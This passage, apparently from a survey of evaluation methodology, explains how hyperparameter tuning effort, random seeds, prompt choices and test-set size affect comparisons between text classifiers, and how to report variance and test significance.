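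*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) criticizes how the formula estimates probabilities. The formula treats the observed trials as if they were all the settings that exist, so it can draw the same trial twice. In the example with four scores, it includes pairs such as 60 and 60, which lower the average. Averaging the higher score over the six pairs of different trials gives 70.7 for n = 2, instead of 69.9. Tang and colleagues proved that the original estimate is too low on average whenever n is greater than one and the scores vary, and that the average over different trials is unbiased.

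The bias can reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues tuned two classifiers on Reuters news stories: a simple neural network and the regularized LSTM of Adhikari and colleagues. They fitted smooth distributions to the scores, so that they knew the true expected maximum, and then simulated thousands of searches. With 25 trials per method, the original estimate put the simple network ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was better. They also tested 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the observed scores. With 50 observed trials and a budget of 20, these intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

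A defender of the original formula can reply that an unbiased estimate may still be a poor one. If a researcher has run 50 trials and wants the expected best of 50, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, so one lucky trial moves it by the full amount. The original formula gives that trial a weight of 64% and divides the rest among the other trials, so its estimate tends to be too low but varies less from one search to the next. The two estimates differ most at the right-hand end of the curve, where n is close to the number of trials, and are close further left. Tang and colleagues don't dispute that the budget affects the comparison, and in their simulations the LSTM needed some tuning before it overtook the simple network.

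### Four meanings of "matched"

Authors who write that they tuned all methods equally may mean any of four things.

| What is equal | What the comparison can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The settings | Which method is better at one particular setting | The setting may suit only one method |
| The number of trials | Which method is better after that many attempts | Trials may differ in cost, and some search ranges are better than others |
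| The computing | Which method is better for a given amount of time and hardware | A small budget favours methods that train quickly |
| The effort to reach each method's best score | Which method has the higher ceiling | The cost of the search drops out of view, and nobody can be sure the search found the best |

Identical settings look fairest, because the two rows then differ only in the method. But a setting that suits one method may be far from ideal for another. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, provide a clear case with LoRA and PiSSA, a variant that starts LoRA's added weights from the main components of the pretrained ones. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, on mathematics problems with both methods. These are mean accuracies over three runs, all with a batch size of 64:

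| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 | 13.23 | 18.11 | PiSSA by 4.9 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | PiSSA by 3.1 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73 | 20.59 | PiSSA by 0.9 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | LoRA by 1.4 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | LoRA by 4.3 |

A paper could report any one of these rows and truthfully say that both methods used identical settings. When each method uses its best rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

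Methods need different learning rates because the training loss curves more sharply around some starting points than others. In the simplest case, the loss is ½λx², where x is a weight's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step with learning rate η changes the distance from x to (1 − ηλ)x. A rate of 1/λ reaches the best value in one step, while any rate above 2/λ moves the weight further away with each step. A method that starts where the curvature is ten times as high therefore needs a rate about ten times lower. On another model, Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues measured about ten times as much curvature for PiSSA as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best rate was ten times lower. Real training is far from this simple case, and they measured the curvature only at the start, but the theory correctly predicted that PiSSA would need the lower rate.

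Identical settings can also put the new method at a disadvantage. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training. Most variants' scores hardly changed, but the score of LoRA-GA, which uses the task's gradients to choose its starting weights, fell from 72.02 to 51.33 on a set of mathematics problems. A table with dropout in every row would be uniform but would be a poor measure of how good LoRA-GA can be.

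An equal number of trials avoids this problem only if the trials cover the right hyperparameters. When Lee and colleagues fixed PiSSA's learning rate at 0.00002 and tried several batch sizes, the best accuracy on the mathematics problems was 16.1. When they fixed the batch size and varied the learning rate, they reached about 20.6. The two settings also interact, because a larger batch usually needs a higher learning rate. An equal number of trials can also require very different amounts of compute, as it would with ten trials each for the SVM and BERT that Lin and colleagues trained on legal texts.

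Giving every system the same compute budget seems to solve the problem of unequal tuning, provided that the systems stay within it. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared three systems that choose and tune a model automatically. Two treated the time budget as a hard limit. The third, the researchers' own, used it only to decide whether to begin another round, so it could run over. The systems therefore used different amounts of time under the same stated budget. The paper recommends reporting both the budget and the time actually used.

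Tuning each method until it stops improving gives the best evidence about the methods, but it takes a lot of compute and has no clear stopping point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on learning by trial and error, sets a looser standard, that every method should have a comparable opportunity to perform well. What counts as comparable depends on the paper's claim. If the claim is that a new design can learn something older designs cannot, both need to be tuned to near their best performance. If the claim is that it works well with little tuning, the methods should be compared after a few tuning trials each, and a baseline that would overtake the new method after a hundred doesn't refute the claim.

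### Choosing where to search

Even with a generous and equal tuning budget, the researcher must decide which hyperparameters to vary and over what range. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this decision can lead to opposite conclusions about the same methods on the same data. Its example uses image classification, but the two training algorithms it compares, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, are also common in text classification. SGD multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate to get the next step. Adam also divides the step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, plus a small constant called epsilon.

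Cooper and colleagues first repeated a well-known experiment that varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. SGD achieved higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also varied epsilon, the two algorithms tied. A large epsilon dominates the divisor in Adam's update, so every weight's step shrinks by nearly the same factor and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum (which averages recent gradients). Adam can therefore match SGD if the search includes large values of epsilon, which the first search left out. Statistical tests can't detect this problem, because running more seeds doesn't test settings outside the search range.

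As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that tries to mislead the researcher. The demon can choose the search ranges and seeds and hide any results, but its computing time is limited. A conclusion is safe if the demon could not have produced the opposite one within that time. They prove that a modified form of random search meets this standard. The guarantee rules out contradictory conclusions within the time limit, but a conclusion that meets the standard may still be false. The researcher must also decide which ranges the demon may use.

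A simpler warning sign is a best setting at the edge of the range tested. For ALBERT, Scherp and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.00001, the lowest in their range, so a lower one might have worked better. ALBERT's accuracy on Ohsumed was 62.31, nine points below BERT's, and it varied far more between runs than any other encoder's. Both facts are consistent with a learning rate that is still too high, though they don't prove it.

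### What remains after retuning

LoRA has so many published variants that it now serves as a test of what tuning can explain. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on these variants, most of them from major conferences and journals. In 46, all results used a fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the rank, which sets how many weights LoRA adds. Tuning is also neglected outside LoRA research. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) examined 20 papers that introduced scientific benchmarks and found that seven had searched systematically for the baseline's settings, three had tuned the baseline on validation data in some other way, and ten had used fixed settings.

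Lee and colleagues then gave LoRA and nine variants the same wide search over learning rates. On Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' best scores on mathematics problems were within 0.84 points of each other, and the top two differed by 0.02. With three larger models they tested only four of the variants, and the gap between best and worst ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. By comparison, PiSSA's developers had reported a gain of around 10% over LoRA on a similar task.

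He and colleagues reached the same result independently with 20 variants and more than 3,000 experiments. At a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA beat LoRA by 11 points on mathematics problems, 64.06 to 52.82. With each method at the best of eight rates, the strongest variant beat LoRA by only 0.08 points, 75.59 to 75.51. They attribute LoRA-GA's lead at the low rate to the size of its first steps. Its gradients start about 100 times as large as LoRA's, so it can learn at a rate that is too low for LoRA. A higher rate gives LoRA the same benefit with no drawback. He and colleagues used a single seed, so the 0.08-point difference does not show which method is better.

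This is less certain for text classification, because the detailed results are for mathematics and programming, and Lee and colleagues warn that they may not hold for encoder models. However, a study by He and colleagues reports the same trend for RoBERTa fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language tasks that consists mostly of classification. Some variants may still be useful. LoRA-One kept a lead of about two points in its developers' own experiments, which included a wide range of learning rates. Lee and colleagues held secondary settings such as the learning-rate schedule fixed, and some variants might benefit from tuning those. Some also have other advantages, such as preserving more of what the model learned in pretraining.

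Retuning studies can also be biased, since a paper is more interesting if the new methods fail. Searching the same range for every method would favour LoRA if the range were centred on LoRA's best rate. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by extending each range until it included the method's best score, and their figures show accuracy falling on both sides of the peak.

### Effort spent on prompts

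For a prompted model, refining the prompt and the way its answer is read takes the place of a hyperparameter search. Proboszcz and Cichosz did this when they classified biomedical articles with four open language models. They started with six prompts, kept the best two, and then compared five ways to turn the model's output into a prediction. Using the probability of "yes" or "no" as the first word, instead of only the word itself, raised the average area under the precision-recall curve from 0.228 to 0.362. Adding three labelled examples raised it to 0.468, and a better way of choosing the examples raised it to 0.476.

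The final score is more than twice the first, with the same models and articles. Part of the increase is specific to the measure, on which a classifier scores higher if it ranks articles by probability, which it can't do with only a "yes" or "no". On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses only the yes-or-no decisions, the tuned configuration with examples scored slightly lower than the one without, 0.163 against 0.171. Gains from tuning a prompt for one measure may not carry over to another.

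The models in the final comparison were tuned unequally. For the prompted models, Proboszcz and Cichosz compared more than 20 configurations on the same scores that they reported. Picking a winner this way inflates its score, an effect that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the winner's curse. The random forest had a search over 36 combinations of settings, which excluded the test articles. The fine-tuned encoders had no search and trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002. SciDeBERTa, an encoder pretrained on scientific text, scored 0.531. The random forest scored 0.513 before tuning and 0.556 after, so it overtook SciDeBERTa only through tuning. A search for SciDeBERTa might have changed the order again.

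Reusing one model's prompt for another creates the same problem as using identical settings. Proboszcz and Cichosz chose their configuration on the four open models and then applied it to two commercial ones. GPT-4.1 nano, the smaller and cheaper of the two, beat GPT-4.1 mini on all 15 topics, with an average of 0.439 against 0.335. This is hard to explain by ability alone, and the configuration may suit nano better. Proboszcz and Cichosz suggest that tuning prompts for each model could noticeably improve results.

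Prompt tuning is also harder to count than a search over learning rates, because an author can reword instructions many times without keeping a record. Automatic prompt optimizers, which write and test new prompts, make the effort measurable. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gave each optimizer the same starting prompt, task description and data, and at most 250 calls to the model. Its results table also has a row for the unoptimized starting prompt. A similar row in a text-classification table would let readers separate what the model can do from what the prompt search added.

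## How much scores change between training runs

Even after a fair hyperparameter search, a model's score depends partly on the random seed. Two BERT runs that differ only in their seed may score a tenth of a point or thirty points apart, depending on the dataset and the settings. Readers need to know how large this spread is to interpret a gain of half a point.

### What differs between two runs

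The seed controls the initial weights of the output layer, the order of the training documents and dropout. Hardware also causes variation, because a graphics processor can sum the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps, so even two runs with the same seed may not match, especially on different machines.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effects of initial weights and data order. They fine-tuned a large version of BERT 2,100 times across four tasks, always with the same hyperparameters. On each of the three small datasets, they combined 25 sets of initial weights with 25 data orders, for 625 runs. One of these datasets was RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation across all RTE runs was 6.9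 points. It still averaged 6.6 points among runs with the same initial weights and 6.7 among runs with the same data order.

Varying either the initial weights or the data order alone therefore produces almost as much spread as varying both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same pattern for pretraining, with five models per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. A small disturbance seems to be enough to change the course of training, so fixing one source of randomness hardly reduces the spread.

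Linear SVMs and logistic regression barely vary, because their training problem has a single best solution and the program reaches it from any starting point. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained up to seven kinds of model per task with 100 seeds each. These are their accuracies, in percent, for classifying sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral:

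| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 91 | 0.0 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 0.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 82 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 96 | 0.1 |
| BERT | 88 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83 | 8.3 |
| XLNet | 78 | 10.0 |

The random forest's score varies a little between runs because it samples documents and features at random. The SVM's spread is zero because the seed has no effect on it, but different training documents would still change its score. XLNet is an encoder model of the same generation as RoBERTa.

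The choice of training and test examples is often the largest source of variation in scores. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source at a time, with 200 runs for each, on five tasks that included two with BERT. Drawing new training and test examples from the same dataset changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. The paper also repeated whole hyperparameter searches 20 times, and differences in the chosen settings caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

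### From 0.07 points to 18

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points. RTE belongs to both collections, and Zhou and colleagues ran it separately for each. In the SuperGLUE runs, its mean accuracy was 69.6 and the standard deviation was 18.22. In the GLUE runs, the mean was 84.0 and the standard deviation was 0.47. RTE has about 2,500 training pairs and QQP more than 360,000, but dataset size alone can't explain the 18.22, since the two sets of RTE runs differed so much.

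The most likely cause is the learning rate, which was 0.00002 for SuperGLUE and 0.00001 for GLUE, although the listed numbers of test pairs also differ. A standard deviation measured with one set of hyperparameters may therefore be useless for another, even with the same model and task. Three runs in the low 80s and two near 50%, the score expected from guessing, would produce roughly the SuperGLUE figures. Dodge and colleagues saw such collapses directly on their three small datasets, where some runs scored about as well as a program that always gives the most common label. On their fourth dataset, a set of 67,000 film-review sentences, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

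*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the score of every run in which RoBERTa-base was trained to predict which of two arguments people had found more convincing. Ten runs had a mean accuracy of 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. Four scored between 52% and 59% and six between 77% and 85%, so none was close to the mean. On a second dataset, one run labelled every pair negative. Its F1 for the positive class was therefore zero, although its accuracy of 50.8% looked no worse than that of several other runs.

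These spreads are far larger than the 0.29 points that Scherp and colleagues reported for RoBERTa-base on the film-review sentences of MR. This may be partly because the studies with large spreads did little tuning. Gong and colleagues did no hyperparameter search and trained for two epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005. Yuan and Zobel gave all the encoders the same learning rate and deliberately didn't tune them. Some pretrained models are also more stable than others. On yes-or-no questions about a text, T5 had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 10.9 for BART, which also has an encoder and a decoder.

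Runs with nearly the same accuracy can still label many examples differently. On QQP, any two of the five runs disagreed on an average of 4% of the question pairs, or about 1,600. Their accuracies still matched almost exactly because each run was right on about half of the question pairs they disagreed on.

### A method that beats itself

Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych did much to alert language researchers to this problem. In a 2017 paper, they reran two published systems that find names in text, changing only the random seed. One system's F1 ranged from 89.88 to 91.00 and the other's from 90.19 to 90.81, so either could score higher in a single-run comparison.

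Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. They trained 100,000 copies of one neural network on each of seven tasks, such as finding names or events, and divided the copies into two groups as if they were two methods. They compared pairs of models with a significance test that should have found a difference in at most 5% of cases. Depending on the task, it did so in 10.7% to 34.5% of cases.

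The test worked properly as a check on whether one trained model would beat another on new sentences, and the luckier copy often would. But a better model does not prove that the method is better. Choosing the best of 50 copies on validation data before each comparison hardly helped, since 9.4% to 29.1% of the pairs still differed significantly.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total variation in scores was about as large as the gains that successive papers had reported on the same benchmarks. Researchers have been slow to account for this variation. Steven Bethard, cited by Zhou and colleagues, analyzed 85 language-processing papers and found that more than half used seeds in a risky way and 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

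### What "±" stands for

The survey's five RoBERTa runs on MR had a mean of 88.68. A paper could follow that number with any of these:

- ±0.29, the standard deviation of the runs.
- ±0.13, the standard error of their mean.
- ±0.36, a 95% confidence interval. If many researchers each made five runs and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

All three describe the same five scores, so a paper that prints "88.68 ± 0.13" without explanation can look twice as precise as one that prints "88.68 ± 0.29". Error bands can also show the full range of scores, as in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), where they run from the lowest to the highest of five models.

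Measures of spread can also be mislabeled. Zhou and colleagues call their 18.22 a variance, but their formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. A reader who trusted the label would take the square root again and get 4.3 points, less than a quarter of the real spread. The formula also divides by the number of runs, whereas the usual sample estimate divides by that number minus one. With five runs, the usual estimate is 12% larger, and confidence intervals require it.

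A paper that reports a standard deviation also has to say what varied. Yuan and Zobel report two scores with standard deviations for BERT on the financial sentences, 0.96 ± 0.005 and 0.88 ± 0.065. The first standard deviation comes from resampling the test sentences for one trained model, and the second from 100 seeds. That one model happened to score eight points above BERT's mean across seeds, which a reader could not have known from the ± 0.005. XLNet's single model scored 0.64, 14 points below its mean.

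Yuan and Zobel conclude from the large spreads that the scores of such models are effectively unknown. This is true of the next single run, but the mean of 100 runs is fairly precise. Its standard error is 6.5/√100 = 0.65 points for BERT and 0.83 for RoBERTa. BERT's five-point lead on the financial sentences is almost five times the standard error of the difference, so BERT was better on average with these settings, though RoBERTa would score higher in many comparisons of single runs.

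### How many runs a half-point gain needs

The usual 95% interval for a mean of n runs is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the runs. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger for small samples, because a few runs give only a rough idea of s. To compare two methods, a researcher needs an interval for the difference between their means. The table gives the half-width of both intervals as a multiple of s, assuming that both methods have the same number of runs and the same spread.

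| Runs per method | Interval for one mean | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.48 s | ±2.27 s |
| 5 | ±1.24 s | ±1.46 s |
| 10 | ±0.72 s | ±0.94 s |

Suppose BERT averages 86.6 on MR, a new method averages 87.1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.3. With three runs each, the gain is 0.5 ± 0.68, so the new method could be worse. With five runs it is 0.5 ± 0.44, which just excludes zero, and with ten it is 0.5 ± 0.28. If the standard deviation is one point instead, even ten runs give 0.5 ± 0.94, and it would take about 32 runs per method to exclude zero.

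Requiring that the two methods' separate confidence intervals not overlap is a stricter test than requiring that the interval for their difference exclude zero. With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.3, BERT's interval ends at 86.97 and the new method's begins at 86.73, so the two overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

These numbers assume that the experiment happens to show a gain of exactly 0.5. A researcher who plans an experiment also wants a good chance of detecting a real gain of that size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use a standard formula for this. For a 90% chance of a significant result, each method needs about

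n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the true standard deviation and Δ the true gain. For a half-point gain, that is about 8 runs per method if σ is 0.3 and 84 if it is one point.

The t-interval works best when scores cluster around their mean. For the ten RoBERTa runs of Gong and colleagues, it extends from 59.8 to 79.6, and most of that range is the gap between the two groups of scores. Printing all ten scores takes one line and is more informative.

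More runs also can't remove an error that all the runs share. If n runs use the same training documents and the same hyperparameter search, the variance of their mean is roughly B + W/n, where B is the variance due to the shared choices and W is the variance between runs. Only W/n shrinks as n grows. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as much as possible from run to run, including how the data is split. Ideally, each run would have its own hyperparameter search, but few researchers have enough computing power for that. When Bouthillier and colleagues used a single search and varied everything else, they came close to the ideal estimate with about 1/51 of the computation.

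### Best seeds and missing failures

Gong and colleagues compared RoBERTa with logistic regression on 55 hand-designed features of persuasive language. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 77.5% on the argument pairs. The ten published RoBERTa scores, plus one separate run with seed 42, allow very different conclusions:

| How to summarize RoBERTa | Accuracy | Difference from logistic regression |
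|---|---|---|
| The separate run with seed 42 | 59.5 | −18.0 |
| Mean of ten runs | 69.7 | −7.8 |
| Median of ten runs | 76.9 | −0.6 |
| Mean of the six runs that did not collapse | 80.2 | +2.7 |
| Best of ten runs | 84.5 | +7.0 |

The study's significance tests used the run with seed 42, in which logistic regression beat RoBERTa by 18 points (p < 0.001). RoBERTa beat logistic regression in four of the ten other runs. On a different dataset of persuasive texts, the seed-42 run overstated RoBERTa's accuracy. It scored 63.3%, ten points above logistic regression, but the ten other runs averaged 54.0%, less than one point above it. Gong and colleagues do report the ten-run means in their main table and caution that their RoBERTa is a simple baseline.

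Dodge and colleagues showed that an older model can score much higher when only its best seed is reported. Earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 for BERT on RTE, and the best of the 625 runs scored 77.3. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, BERT's best run scored 91.4, higher than the published results of the newer models XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Some of this improvement is luck with the particular examples, because the researchers selected and scored the best run on the same validation data, which for RTE is only 277 sentence pairs.

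Comparisons are also distorted when one paper reports its mean score and another reports its best. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of one point, a method that is truly one point better would therefore look about half a point worse if its mean were compared with the other method's best of ten. This puts pressure on careful authors to report their best run too.

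Leaving out collapsed runs is easier to defend, because anyone whose classifier did no better than guessing would train it again. For that user, the mean without collapsed runs (80.2) describes RoBERTa better than the mean of all runs (69.7). But failing four times in ten is a real drawback of the method, and the mean without those runs hides it. Removing failures only from the proposed method's row also gives that method an unfair advantage. Leaving them out is acceptable if researchers fix a rule before they see any test scores, apply it to every row and report how many runs failed. For example, they could exclude runs that score no better on the validation set than always predicting the most common label.

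Bouthillier and colleagues suggest instead reporting the probability that one run of the new method beats one run of the old. They accept an improvement only if this probability is high enough. In the example above, RoBERTa beat logistic regression in four runs out of ten.

### The expected best of n runs

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, argue that a paper's best run proves only that a model once reached a certain score, which other researchers can't refute however many worse results they get. Papers also rarely state how many runs the best one was chosen from. Bajgar et al. still see a good reason to care about the best run, because someone who needs a classifier can train several and use the one that does best on validation data.

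They therefore propose to estimate the expected test score of the model that a user would pick from n runs. The calculation resembles the one for the best of n hyperparameter trials, except that validation scores determine the order and the researcher averages the test scores. For normally distributed scores the result is

μ + ρ × σ × c

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores, and c is 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten.

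When only the seed varied, Bajgar and colleagues measured correlations between validation and test scores of just 0.10 and 0.18 for two models, one for images and one for reading comprehension. With ρ at 0.18, choosing the best of ten runs on validation data raises the expected test score by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Reporting the highest of ten test scores raises the expected reported score by 1.54 standard deviations. When hyperparameters varied as well, the correlation for the reading model rose to 0.83. Validation data is therefore much more reliable for choosing hyperparameters than for choosing seeds, which also explains why picking the best of 50 copies helped Reimers and Gurevych so little.

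The expected best of n suits a user who will train several models and keep one. Bajgar and colleagues consider the mean or median more appropriate for someone who can train only once or who must retrain the classifier for every customer. Authors also have to choose n, and they could pick a value that favours their own method. Publishing every validation and test score avoids this problem, because readers can then calculate whichever summary they need.

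### What varies when nobody trains the model

A prompted language model has no initial output weights or order of training data to vary between runs. Its row in a table often has a single number without a "±", which can make its score look as steady as an SVM's. But the score depends on choices that could easily have been different, such as the wording of the instructions, the names of the labels, and the choice and order of examples in the prompt. Many systems also sample their answers at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable next token.

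*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports how scores vary with the seed and with the prompt. The model is deterministic in these experiments, so the seed changes only which validation documents the researchers use to calibrate its decisions. On Reuters news stories, three seeds gave a micro-averaged score of 62.76 with a standard deviation of 1.86. With a different prompt template, the score rose about 15 points to 78.08, with a standard deviation of 2.65. That increase is several times the spread between seeds. The macro-averaged score hardly changed between templates (66.09 and 66.00).

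On two other datasets in the same study, all three seeds gave the same scores. A "± 0.00" of this kind shows that changing the calibration documents didn't affect the scores, but changing the template still might have. Similarly, sending one prompt to a model twenty times at temperature 0 tests little more than whether the output is repeatable.

To get a spread comparable to BERT's, authors can write several reasonable prompts in advance, draw several random sets of examples, and report the mean and standard deviation over the combinations. If they instead choose the best prompt on validation data, that choice is part of the method, so they need to repeat it with different validation documents. Reporting whichever prompt did best on the test set inflates the score, as reporting the best seed does.

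When a fine-tuned model generates its answers, both training and sampling can make its scores vary. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured how often fine-tuned models gave harmful answers. At temperature 0, all the variation came from the training seed. At 0.7, random sampling added more variation, and one small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Researchers can separate the two sources by generating several answers per question from each trained model.

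### When one run is enough

A single run is enough for a method that gives the same result every time, such as a linear SVM on a fixed split, and can be enough when the gap between methods is very large. If both methods' scores have the same known standard deviation s across runs, the difference between two single runs will be within about 2.8 s of the true difference 95% of the time. With s at 0.3 points, a gap must exceed 0.83 points to be distinguished from run-to-run variation. A half-point gain is too small, but BERT's ten-point lead over the SVM on MR is well above the threshold.

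This rule requires knowing s, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. For the survey's RoBERTa runs on MR, the standard deviation is 0.29, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.83. Occasional collapses are an even bigger problem, because a sixth run can fail after five good ones.

When training is expensive, researchers can repeat a few representative comparisons instead of the whole table. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports single runs for many combinations of model and task in its main table, and three runs each for two models on three tests in a smaller table. The paper warns that three runs are too few to establish statistical significance, which is reasonable for close results but too cautious for the largest gaps. For example, three runs are enough to show that one model scored higher on a test of general knowledge after training on real text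 (76.97, with a standard deviation of 0.13) than after training on random inputs (71.8, with a standard deviation of 0.35).

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and spent weeks interpreting small score differences between training datasets. Then they trained one configuration with three seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had measured, so they had to withdraw five conclusions. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per configuration, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points about 40, which was more than they had the resources for in either case. These run counts are rough, because three runs only narrowed the true standard deviation to between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

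Kirouane and Petrocheilos did find one clear difference in accuracy. They grouped 15 separately trained models by whether training had included a certain second phase, rather than repeating a single configuration, and accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the groups (p = 0.0008). Grouping runs this way lets each expensive model serve as a repetition for several questions. It works only if the groups don't also differ in some other way that affects the score.

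Bajgar and colleagues accept that some projects can barely manage to train their model once. They criticize researchers who can train many times and use the extra runs to find a better-looking score. Researchers limited to a single run can still report it honestly, as long as they say it is a single run and don't present a small gain as an established improvement.

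## Whether the test set can show the difference

A model's test score is uncertain even if the model never changes after training. The 3,554 test sentences in MR are a sample of all the film-review sentences the model might have to classify, and it would get a few more or a few fewer wrong on another sample. Retraining with new seeds doesn't reveal this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test sentences.

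Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a score near 50 typically moves by about 5 when the questions change, so a lead of 2 is little evidence that one model is better. Only someone who cares solely about the test documents, such as an archivist with one fixed collection to sort, can ignore this variation.

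### The margin around a single score

Suppose a model labels each new document correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent of each other. The standard error of its accuracy on n test documents is then

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For an accuracy of 98% on the 2,189 test documents of R8, the standard error is 0.30 points and the margin ±0.6. For 87% on MR, they are 0.56 and ±1.1. These are the margins for the BERT-base scores in the survey by Scherp and colleagues:

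| Benchmark | Accuracy | 95% margin in points | Margin in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 87.21 | ±0.8 | 57 |
| R8 | 98.03 | ±0.6 | 13 |
| R52 | 96.17 | ±0.7 | 19 |
| Ohsumed | 71.46 | ±1.4 | 56 |
| MR | 86.61 | ±1.1 | 40 |

Many of the gaps that decide a ranking are smaller than the test set's margin of error. On MR, the graph method ConTextING-RoBERTa leads plain RoBERTa by 0.75 points, and on Ohsumed, DistilBERT leads BERT by 0.2 in the survey's main table. On R8, BERT mislabels only 43 stories, so a new method would have to correct 13 of them without making any new mistakes to gain 0.6 points. The version of MR with 1,066 test sentences has a margin of ±2.0 points.

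When Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the training and test examples of three classification tasks, the scores varied about as much as the formula predicts. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) provides a check on a small test set. Its classifiers choose the right medical specialty from a patient's description, and were trained and tested on five random splits with 546 test narratives each. For the SVM, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 1.57 points, and the observed value was 1.59. That match is partly luck, because five splits give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Across the six methods, the observed values ranged from 0.96 to 2.62, while the formula predicts 1.6 to 2.0.

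The formula gives too small a margin when errors come in clusters. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) describes a test set of 20,343 seconds of video, in which a classifier had to decide whether a particular mouse was visible. They came from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip, and neighbouring seconds look nearly alike, so Williams averaged the scores within each combination and counted 176 observations. Text has a milder form of this problem. Posts in a newsgroup thread quote each other, so the 7,532 test posts of 20 Newsgroups probably contain less information than 7,532 unrelated texts.

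### Two models on the same documents

The methods in a results table normally share a test set, and a sentence that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others. A paired comparison removes the effect of this shared difficulty, so the margin of error for the gap between two models is usually smaller than it would be with separate test sets. If two models with 87% accuracy were tested on separate sets of 3,554 sentences, the standard error of the gap would be √2 times that of one score, or 0.8 points, and the margin would be ±1.6 points.

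For accuracy, the standard paired method is McNemar's test, which uses only the documents that exactly one of the two models labels correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each such document is like a coin toss that either model could win. With b documents that only the first model gets right and c that only the second does, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a new method labels 21 more MR sentences correctly than BERT does, a gap of 0.6 points. The result depends on how often the models disagree:

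| | 201 disagreements | 61 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new method is right | 111 | 41 |
| Only BERT is right | 90 | 20 |
| z | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| p-value | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Gap with 95% interval, in points | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally accurate. The two columns would look the same in a results table, which shows only the two accuracies. A gap of 21 sentences is significant only if the models disagree on fewer than about 115 sentences.

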